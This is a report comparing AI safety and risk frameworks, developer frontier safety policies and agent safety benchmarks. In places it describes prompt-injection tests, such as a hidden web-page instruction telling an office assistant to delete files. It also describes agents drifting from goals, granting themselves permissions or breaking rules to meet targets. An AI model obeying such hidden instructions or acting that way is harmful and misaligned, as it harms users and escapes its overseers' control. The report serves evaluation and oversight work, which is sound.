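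The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Journalists have since used both words to describe it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (June 2026), on a bill that would give the center a basis in law, calls it a security center, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) calls it a center for AI safety.

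CAISI's current remit is hard to check from outside. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that its director resigned in July 2026 after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. By November, according to ABC News, the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research.

The international network that links such institutes has dropped both words too. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the members do together, including joint tests, but doesn't specify which harms they look for. A company can't cite any of these names as official support for putting security inside or outside safety.

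### When the questionnaire and the report don't match

Suppose the maker of the office assistant wants to sell it to an insurer. The insurer's "AI safety" questionnaire follows J-AISI's ten headings, so it includes a question about whether outsiders can manipulate the assistant into leaking records. The maker's safety team has tested for insults, false information and bias, but for this question it refers the insurer to the company's security report. That report covers only logins, the network and the database, because the security team thought the safety team was responsible for testing how the model responds to text. The questionnaire answers and the security report are both accurate, but nobody has tested whether a hidden instruction could make the assistant leak records.

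The maker has lost the chance to find the fault before a customer or an attacker does. If the insurer notices the gap, the maker has to run the test late, perhaps with a contract waiting, and the insurer has a reason to doubt the other answers. If the insurer doesn't notice, it will believe somebody has checked the assistant for leaks, and after an incident the maker will have no result to show. It can also happen that both teams test for leaks, but on different versions of the assistant, and the customer receives two results that disagree.

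The task force described the split in responsibilities but recorded no incident resulting from it, so it is unclear how common such gaps are. A company can look for its own gaps with little effort by describing an incident in one sentence, without using "safety" or "security", and asking both teams which test covers it and which version of the product they ran that test on.

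## Which public frameworks can a company cite, and what does each ask it to evaluate?

An insurer in Tokyo may send its suppliers a questionnaire with J-AISI's ten headings, while a bank in Frankfurt may ask about the EU AI Act and a buyer in Chicago about NIST's framework. The AI Act creates legal duties. NIST, ISO and IEC describe how an organisation should manage risk, and J-AISI and Singapore publish lists of things to test. None of them sets a minimum score for an AI product, so a company always has to set part of the standard itself.

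### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk uses include credit scoring for loans, software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A shop's refund chatbot normally isn't high-risk, and its supplier mainly has to make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI.

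Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require a high-risk system to have risk management throughout its life, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for the companies that use it, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 also requires tests before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set the numbers for these thresholds. The provider of a loan system might decide that approval rates for equally qualified applicants of two nationalities may differ by at most one percentage point, and check this on 50,000 past applications.

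The EU AI Act does not usually require an outside body to check a company's assessment of a high-risk system. Under Article 43, the supplier of a credit-scoring system checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. Some systems do need third-party certification, such as certain biometric ones and products like medical devices for which other EU law already requires an outside body. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *ビジョンペーパー AI利活用促進に向けたAIセーフティ評価に関する事業実証* (2025), a paper on trials of AI safety evaluation in business, gives third-party certification as an example of the EU's duties for high-risk AI, but this duty applies only to those systems.

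The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to apply to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A manager who justified a testing budget with the August 2026 deadline now needs another justification or a longer plan.

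The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The European Union explains that AI performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only makes a warehouse robot faster doesn't qualify. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, its description of the product can affect which duties apply.

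These changes also apply to providers outside Europe that place AI systems on the EU market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The standards that would explain how to meet the Act's general requirements are still missing. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. If a system conforms to a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements. The Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

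The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That month, European Parliament Research described the other standards as still under development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets quality management system requirements for any organisation that provides AI systems. The supplier of a loan system can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for the system's accuracy or robustness. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no presumption of conformity.

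### Voluntary frameworks for managing risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", a bank decides who answers for its AI and how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it describes the loan system and the people it affects. Under "measure", it chooses and runs tests, and under "manage", it decides whether to fix the system, accept the remaining risk or withdraw it. In one item under "measure", NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk doesn't exceed its tolerance, which the organisation sets itself.

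The agency's generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024) applies this to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, help with chemical or biological weapons, and leaks of personal data. It suggests more than 200 actions, such as checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. An engineer would still have to decide how many citations to check and how many errors to allow.

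A company that cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework should give the version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A year later, the Japan AI Safety Institute was still comparing its guide with version 1.0, from 2023. A company that cites version 1.0 to justify testing for misinformation or bias might find less support in a revised version.

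A company still needs to check whether a framework on an official list is in force. The Japan AI Safety Institute's web page of foreign frameworks includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It describes how to identify, analyse, treat and monitor risks. Risk here means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a company that follows the standard has to say whose objectives it considered. The standard gives guidance and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it.

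Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, at version 1.2 since March 2026, are based on ten principles: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries behind them want developers, providers and business users to work together on the first seven. Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, which the Japan AI Safety Institute says sets out the responsibilities of the whole country, including businesses, but the Guidelines remain voluntary.

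### A certificate for the process

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of these documents that a company can readily be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. One control requires it to define how it will test its AI systems and against which criteria. An independent certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

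Such a certificate shows that the organisation has a process and that an auditor found it in working order. Customers easily misread the certificate as proof that a given product passed a safety test.

Suppose a company requires its office assistant to resist at least 90% of 500 hidden instructions before release. The new version resists 460, or 92%, so the company records the result and releases it. An auditor would find the rule, the test and the signed record in order, even though the assistant still obeys the other 40 instructions. Another certified company might require 99%, and its certificate would look the same.

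A certificate's scope can also mislead. The certificate covers only the activities it names, which may include the company's hospital products but not its office assistant.

A test report, by contrast, may no longer apply once a supplier updates the model. The maker's process determines whether anyone then repeats the test, so a customer about to sign a five-year contract has good reason to ask about both the report and the process.

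EN 18286 also covers an organisation's quality management, so it has the same limit as ISO/IEC 42001. Japan AISI's guide covers both technical evaluations, which examine data, inputs, outputs and settings, and management evaluations, which examine company policies, training and documents. A company that says it carried out an evaluation under the guide could mean either type.

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for assessing AI systems themselves. The Japan AI Safety Institute reported in March 2026 that the framework was still unfinished. A private tester can already issue a certificate for a chatbot, but the customer would have to find out which criteria the tester used and who wrote them.

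### Lists of things to test

Singapore publishes both policy and test material. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) covers nine areas, including data, incident reporting, testing and content provenance, and is partly advice to governments. *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023) is closer to a test plan. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes it as a classification of evaluations for large language models, with recommended tests and approaches. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that runs such tests.

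In 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a draft starter kit for testing whole applications. It focused on four risks: false output, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts written to defeat safeguards. All of this guidance is voluntary.

For its own guide, J-AISI drew on the first two Singaporean documents and on British, American and Japanese ones. It took six of the ten principles in the Guidelines as the "key elements" of AI safety: human-centricity, safety in the narrow sense, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Human-centricity means helping people pursue their own well-being and not violating human rights. Transparency covers giving people information and keeping the system open to checking.

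These elements are too general to test, so Japan AISI collected more specific items from the source documents, kept those that related to at least one element, and arranged them under ten perspectives:

| Perspective | Key elements | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Control of harmful output | Human-centricity, safety, fairness | Can a harmless text and a harmless image together produce a harmful answer? |
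| Prevention of misinformation and manipulation | Human-centricity, safety, transparency | Does the answer agree with the documents the system retrieved? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Human-centricity, fairness, transparency | Do generated pictures of engineers show mostly men? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Human-centricity, safety | Does a request outside the intended use lead to harmful output? |
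| Privacy protection | Privacy | Can someone identify a person by combining several answers? |
| Security | Security | Does the system keep running under repeated, costly inputs? |
| Explainability | Transparency | Does the system show the grounds for its output? |
| Robustness | Safety, transparency | Does it answer the same question consistently? |
| Data quality | Safety, fairness, transparency | Can the company trace where the data came from? |
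| Verifiability | Transparency | Do logs and documentation allow checks under the other nine? |

The number of headings a company has tested is a poor measure of its coverage, because six of the ten relate to transparency and one each to privacy and security. A company could test all six transparency headings and report that it had covered most of the guide without knowing whether its chatbot leaks customer records.

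The guide is also easier to use in full for a company that trains its own model than for one that buys a model, because some checks require information that only the model's developer has. The provider of a shop's chatbot, for example, can trace the shop's documents but doesn't know what is in the model's training data.

Many of the checks depend on whether a score is acceptable, but the guide gives no figure. Japan AISI discusses one threshold, for a filter that uses a score to separate hostile images from ordinary ones. If the threshold is too high, the filter lets hostile images through, and if it is too low, it blocks ordinary ones. The guide explains this trade-off but doesn't recommend a value. That is reasonable, because a bank and a photo-editing app would probably choose different values, but the company then has to defend its choice without help from the guide.

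In July 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) wrote that companies hesitate to adopt AI because they have no clear standard for how much safety work is enough. It gave the example of health care, where an industry group had already published a list of points for sellers of generative AI to check. Nobody had settled how many of those points a product must satisfy to be called trustworthy, and adding more test items would not have solved that problem.

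### The July 2026 checks for AI agents

Version 1.20 extends the guide to AI agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents, added checks to several existing perspectives and created a new heading, "observation and control". The new heading has two parts, one on an agent's autonomous behaviour and the other on the agent's interaction with its environment.

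Earlier advice relied mostly on prevention, such as limiting in advance what a system can open or do. Japan AISI argues that this isn't enough for a system that chooses its own steps, because testers can't foresee every step. Observation means continuously monitoring the whole system for problems, such as an agent starting a task it has no permission for. Control means being able to stop or correct the system.

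For autonomous behaviour, the main concern is that an agent drifts away from what its user wanted. If a company lets its office assistant plan a week of work, the guide would have it check three sets of things:

- Prevention: whether the assistant can open only the files and tools it needs.
- Observation: whether the company can detect tampering with the assistant's memory, gradual departures from the original goal, and risky actions such as deleting files or giving itself more permissions.
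- Control: whether a person can step in and stop such an action.

The guide also suggests checking whether the company can retrieve the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Japan AISI notes that some people oppose storing this text on safety grounds, and suggests a compromise in which the company encrypts the text and reads it only to find the cause after something has gone wrong.

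The part on interaction with the environment covers tools, databases, machines and other agents. A company should know how many agents it has running and what each has done. It should also check that an agent cannot send confidential data to an outside service or switch off a robot's safety device. Because one agent's mistake can set off others, the company should also check whether a person can stop the chain.

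J-AISI recommends both reading the design documents and testing the system. For the office assistant, a tester could confirm from the documents that it has no permission to delete files. The tester could then hide an instruction in a web page telling the assistant to delete 200 files, and see whether the log records the attempt, whether an alert reaches somebody and whether that person can stop the assistant. The checks cover whether a person can intervene, but not how quickly. An agent could delete 200 files in a few seconds, so the company should set its own time limit for intervening.

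In Japan AISI's guide, how strict an evaluation should be depends on how independently the agent acts (assisting, partly autonomous or fully autonomous) and what it can affect (limited exchanges of information, other digital systems or the physical world). A chatbot that pays small refunds by itself and asks staff about large ones is partly autonomous and acts on digital systems. Under the guide, evaluators should also consider an agent's indirect effects where appropriate, though these are generally left out for other systems.

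The Japan AI Safety Institute's official summary slides are not a safe substitute for the full guide. They list a new agent check under robustness, on consistent output in exchanges between agents, and another under misinformation, but the guide has no agent checks in either section. Japan AISI's page for the guide offers version 1.20 only in Japanese, so a foreign customer may turn to the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10) Summary* (2025). That summary predates "observation and control", and the customer may wonder where the supplier found that heading.

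### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Issuer | Binding? | Object | Risks covered | Evidence required | Pass mark? | Who may certify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 and generative AI profile | NIST | No | Organisation and its AI systems | Harm to people, organisations and the environment; 12 risks for generative AI | None required; suggests tests and records | No; the organisation sets its tolerance | Nobody |
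| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | No, unless a contract requires it | Organisation | Risks from its AI, and effects on people | Policies, assessments, records, audits | For the process only | Independent certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | No | Organisation | Effects of uncertainty on objectives | None required | No | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | EU | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | System and its intended use | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Tests, technical documentation, logs, quality management | The provider defines thresholds | Often the provider itself; outside bodies for some systems |
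| AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | Two Japanese ministries | No | Developers, providers and business users | Ten principles | None required | No | Nobody |
| Evaluation guide 1.20 | J-AISI | No | Data, model, system or agent | Six elements, mainly effects on end users | Suggests tests and document reviews | No | Nobody; outside evaluators can help |
| Generative AI framework and testing guidance | Singapore | No | Models, applications and governance | Varies; includes false or harmful output and data leaks | Suggests tests | No | No official certifier |

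The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark, because a provider that sets its threshold before testing can't lower it unnoticed after a bad result. A company can do the same under any of the voluntary frameworks with almost no extra work.

### Reasons to evaluate and methods for doing it

A company may evaluate its system because a law requires it, because a contract requires it, or because it is good practice. Of these frameworks, only the AI Act legally requires evaluation, and only for some companies. From December 2027, the supplier of a loan system in the EU will be able to tell its board that the law requires testing. The high-risk rules won't give the supplier of a refund chatbot that argument, although data protection or consumer law may give it another.

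Contracts can make a voluntary document binding. If an insurer buys only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, suppliers have a commercial reason to get one. The insurer could instead write J-AISI's privacy and security checks into its contracts. For a product that handles customer records, it would learn more about the product from those checks than from the certificate. It would also have to specify the results it expects.

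The remaining frameworks are based on good practice. Japan AISI says the purpose of evaluation is to confirm that a system's safety has been maintained or improved, so that users aren't harmed. That is a sound reason, but a finance director can't tell from it what will happen if the company runs only half the tests.

J-AISI and Singapore offer the most guidance on method, with items that an engineer can turn into test questions, followed by NIST's profile. The Guidelines and the two ISO/IEC standards mostly describe how to organise the work. The AI Act names qualities such as accuracy and robustness but leaves the methods largely to standards that don't exist yet.

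So a company will usually have to cite at least two documents. A loan system's supplier could cite the AI Act as its reason for evaluating and adapt J-AISI's test, which changes personal attributes, as its method. The chatbot's supplier could cite its contract with the shop and use J-AISI's checks along with its own questions about refunds. In each case the company itself has to explain why the second document is a suitable way to meet the first, since neither document covers this. The EU's remaining standards could make that explanation easier for high-risk systems if CEN and CENELEC finish them before December 2027.

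## How far do AI developers' own safety frameworks agree?

The supplier of a refund chatbot usually buys its model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and may want to cite that developer's safety policy alongside a public framework. This kind of policy, generally called a frontier safety framework, describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Developers broadly agree on how to design a framework and on a short list of dangers, but they disagree on how capable a model must be before they act and on what they must then do.

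### What a framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks.

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The developer names a severe risk, such as help with a biological weapon, and works out how a model could lead to it. It then sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. Evaluators test models against the threshold, for example by comparing how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to limit what users can get from it and protect it against theft, because a thief could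 run a copy without any filters. Other rules determine who approves a release and when work has to stop.

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover model theft. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release and eight give conditions for stopping development. Seven include an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate what the model can do. A quick test without tools can miss what a patient attacker would find. These counts don't measure how strong each element is. For example, Microsoft describes its thresholds in words, while xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores.

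### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) name their levels differently and attach different consequences to them.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
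| Levels | Four thresholds, each with its own description | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds just below the critical ones |
| What a level triggers | Planned safeguards, and an analysis in a public Risk Report | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a check of the remaining risk; for critical levels, also a safety case |
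| Rule for going ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |

Even where all three frameworks cover the same danger, they measure it differently. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires that the model significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. OpenAI's High level concerns similar novices but requires only that the model help them create a known threat more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google considers people with low to medium resources and measures how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A model that could help a biology graduate make a working pathogen, but not spread it, would probably reach OpenAI's level but might not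 reach Anthropic's.

Research automation shows the same problem. Anthropic's threshold applies if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google's automation level requires roughly comparable costs, so a model that did the job at three times the cost would cross only Anthropic's threshold. Both companies also have a test based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's test is whether progress has doubled from its normal rate. In its example, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would instead grow 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's test is whether AI has "substantially" accelerated progress, with no number given.

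None of Anthropic's four thresholds deals specifically with cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first applied its highest level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes its Astra model as the first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step.

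OpenAI had already acted on preliminary evidence. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. These steps fit the rule that Critical models need safeguards during development. But OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving its systems and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much of this it would have done because of the threshold alone.

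The companies also differ on how far a competitor's behaviour can justify the risk from their own models. Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Anthropic also allows this argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision, its board and a separate trust must approve the Risk Report.

### The scores of twelve developers

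In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve developers' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each developer on 65 weighted criteria and published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each score. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

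They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 60% and 0% while another scored 0% and 40%. Their totals would be 30% and 20%, but the peer ceiling would be 50%. The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. If all twelve frameworks had the same content, the ceiling would equal the median, so the gap is a rough measure of how much they differ. It probably overstates the difference, because the scores are partly subjective and taking the highest of twelve favors the most generous marking.

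| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Developers' median scores are highest for risk treatment (safeguards) and lowest for risk identification. Judged by the best practice available, governance is strongest, and risk analysis and evaluation is weakest. Most developers scored near zero on plans to find unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

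The study scores documents, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. It records whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so the 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

### The mismatch with established risk management

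Some of the low scores may arise because established risk management methods don't suit frontier AI very well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led literature review, concludes that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it. But it also notes that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly address systems built for narrow tasks.

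Established risk management starts from a product's intended use and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, whereas a frontier framework starts from what a model can do. For example, "Can help a novice create a known biological threat" describes an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how many people would die.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and failure to apply what experts already agree on. Common terms might help with the conflicts, but they can't make up for the lack of a method for estimating how likely an attack is. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions. It is not fully independent of the scoring study, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which produced that study, are authors of both.

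### Company policies in law

Two laws now build on these policies. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had legal duties since August 2025. They can use the EU's code of practice to show how they meet those duties. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework, and for each systemic risk they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached.

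California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with what they wrote. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks have also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act.

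The EU code and the California law make developers' frameworks more alike in form, but each developer still sets its own thresholds. A developer that promises little has less to violate, so fines for violations may encourage vague wording.

The laws also led OpenAI (2026) to publish a second framework for legal purposes in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework uses Tiers 1 to 3 instead of High and Critical. For biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 have almost the same wording as High and Critical. But the new framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe harm.

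In its main policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and it covers California's definition in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people would be severe under OpenAI's legal framework but probably not catastrophic under Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic keeps this separation in the July 2026 edition of its policy, so customers who ask either company for "the safety framework" need to specify which one they mean.

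### What a business customer can learn from them

Suppose an insurer wants to buy an AI office assistant that also helps staff assess claims, and the supplier reports that the underlying model stayed below every critical threshold. The insurer would know that the developer found no sign of certain extreme abilities, but not whether the assistant treats claimants of different nationalities alike or reveals one customer's medical records to another.

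Anthropic and Google both say they handle other risks through other policies. The frontier assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, measured against the critical and tracked levels, so an insurer would learn nothing from it about insurance claims.

Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies are exceptions. METR lists illegal discrimination among the risks in Cohere's policy and large-scale unlawful discrimination among those in NVIDIA's. But neither developer can test the insurer's documents, permissions and settings on its own.

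The insurer can still use a developer's framework to check how the developer guards the model against theft and who can stop a release. The insurer may also want to know what would make the developer pause, because a pause like OpenAI's could delay an upgrade the supplier has promised.

### The defence of variety

Developers can defend their differing rules by arguing that nobody yet knows which thresholds work. Anthropic (2026) presented its February 2026 rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with its policy, and its change log partly supports this. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish a safety margin it had promised, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised the one for novel weapons in May. If a regulator had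 imposed the 2023 wording on all developers, they would have had to use thresholds that Anthropic has since replaced.

Other developers are revising their rules too. Rijo notes that Google published four editions of its safety framework in 23 months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a framework for training safeguards that the company was still working on.

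The comparison studies support this defence for thresholds but much less for governance. The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. A developer doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for others to learn from the changes.

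Learning doesn't fully explain Anthropic's rewrite either. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Better tests of thresholds wouldn't settle that judgement about competitors.

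Some of the differences look easy to reduce now. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with weapons to what tools available in 2021 could provide, while Google compares it to a world without generative AI. Each company could test its models against both baselines and publish both results while keeping its own threshold.

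## Do different evaluation methods give different verdicts on the same system?

Suppose two laboratories test the same AI office assistant for an insurer, and one calls it safe while the other doesn't. They may have tested for different risks, tested for the same risk in different ways, or got the same results but applied different pass marks. A shared definition of AI safety would help mainly in the first case. Studies from 2025 and 2026 contain examples of all three. Most compare models rather than finished products, and none compares complete frameworks such as J-AISI's guide and NIST's.

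### Different risks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target. These are the shares of unsafe results for four of the models:

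| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

A buyer worried about misuse by staff would reject Grok 4.20, but a buyer who looked only at AgentDojo would choose it. Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure agreement among the benchmarks, which is 1 if they all rank the models identically and 0 if there is no agreement. They got 0.10, about what chance would produce.

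The AgentDojo column needs checking before it is relied on. It reports that GPT-5.4 obeyed every hidden instruction, yet the model obeyed none of the 50 in InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result genuine because the models ranked similarly across four of its simulated workplaces. But the rankings would agree equally well if the scale were reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the figure by subtracting a security score from one, so misreading the direction of that score would reverse the scale. If that happened, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe model on three of the four benchmarks, and much of the contradiction would disappear.

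Another comparison, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), also found weak agreement. The median correlation between its three agent benchmarks' rankings of 18 models was 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Two of the benchmarks had seemed to rank models in opposing orders in an earlier panel of seven, with a correlation of -0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with all 18 models. Twelve models may also be too few to show much about how benchmarks relate to each other.

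### From a written policy to a score

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) starts from written policies, as a company might. Contreras wrote ten, drawing on research, model providers' usage rules and regulation such as the EU AI Act. One forbids an AI from revealing or inventing personal information about real people, or helping to impersonate anyone without consent.

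Aymara AI, a tool made by Contreras's company, generated 25 prompts from each policy, all meant to provoke a violation. Twenty models answered all 250 prompts in May and June 2025, and the tool labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the tool had labelled inconsistently. A human rater then checked 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the tool on 93% of them.

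The models' average share of safe answers ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Scores varied more between policies, averaging 95.7% across all models for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The latter score is low partly because the policy treats imitation of public figures as a clear violation, whereas developers may see it as satire. The same models would probably score higher under the policy of a company that allows parody.

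The ranking also depends on the policy. Grok 3 came thirteenth overall, 17.5 points behind Claude Haiku 3.5. But on privacy and impersonation, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored only 45.5%, and Grok 3 scored at least 40.9% under every policy, so Claude Haiku 3.5's lead was at most one answer out of 22. Even the overall ranking is weak evidence for choosing a supplier, because no two models differed significantly after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons.

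### Different tests of the same risk

If shared definitions were enough to produce agreement, benchmarks based on the same source should agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined five benchmarks that take their harm categories from major AI providers' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the AI judge with its instructions, scale and cut-off) and tested all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

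The models' answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, received these verdicts:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
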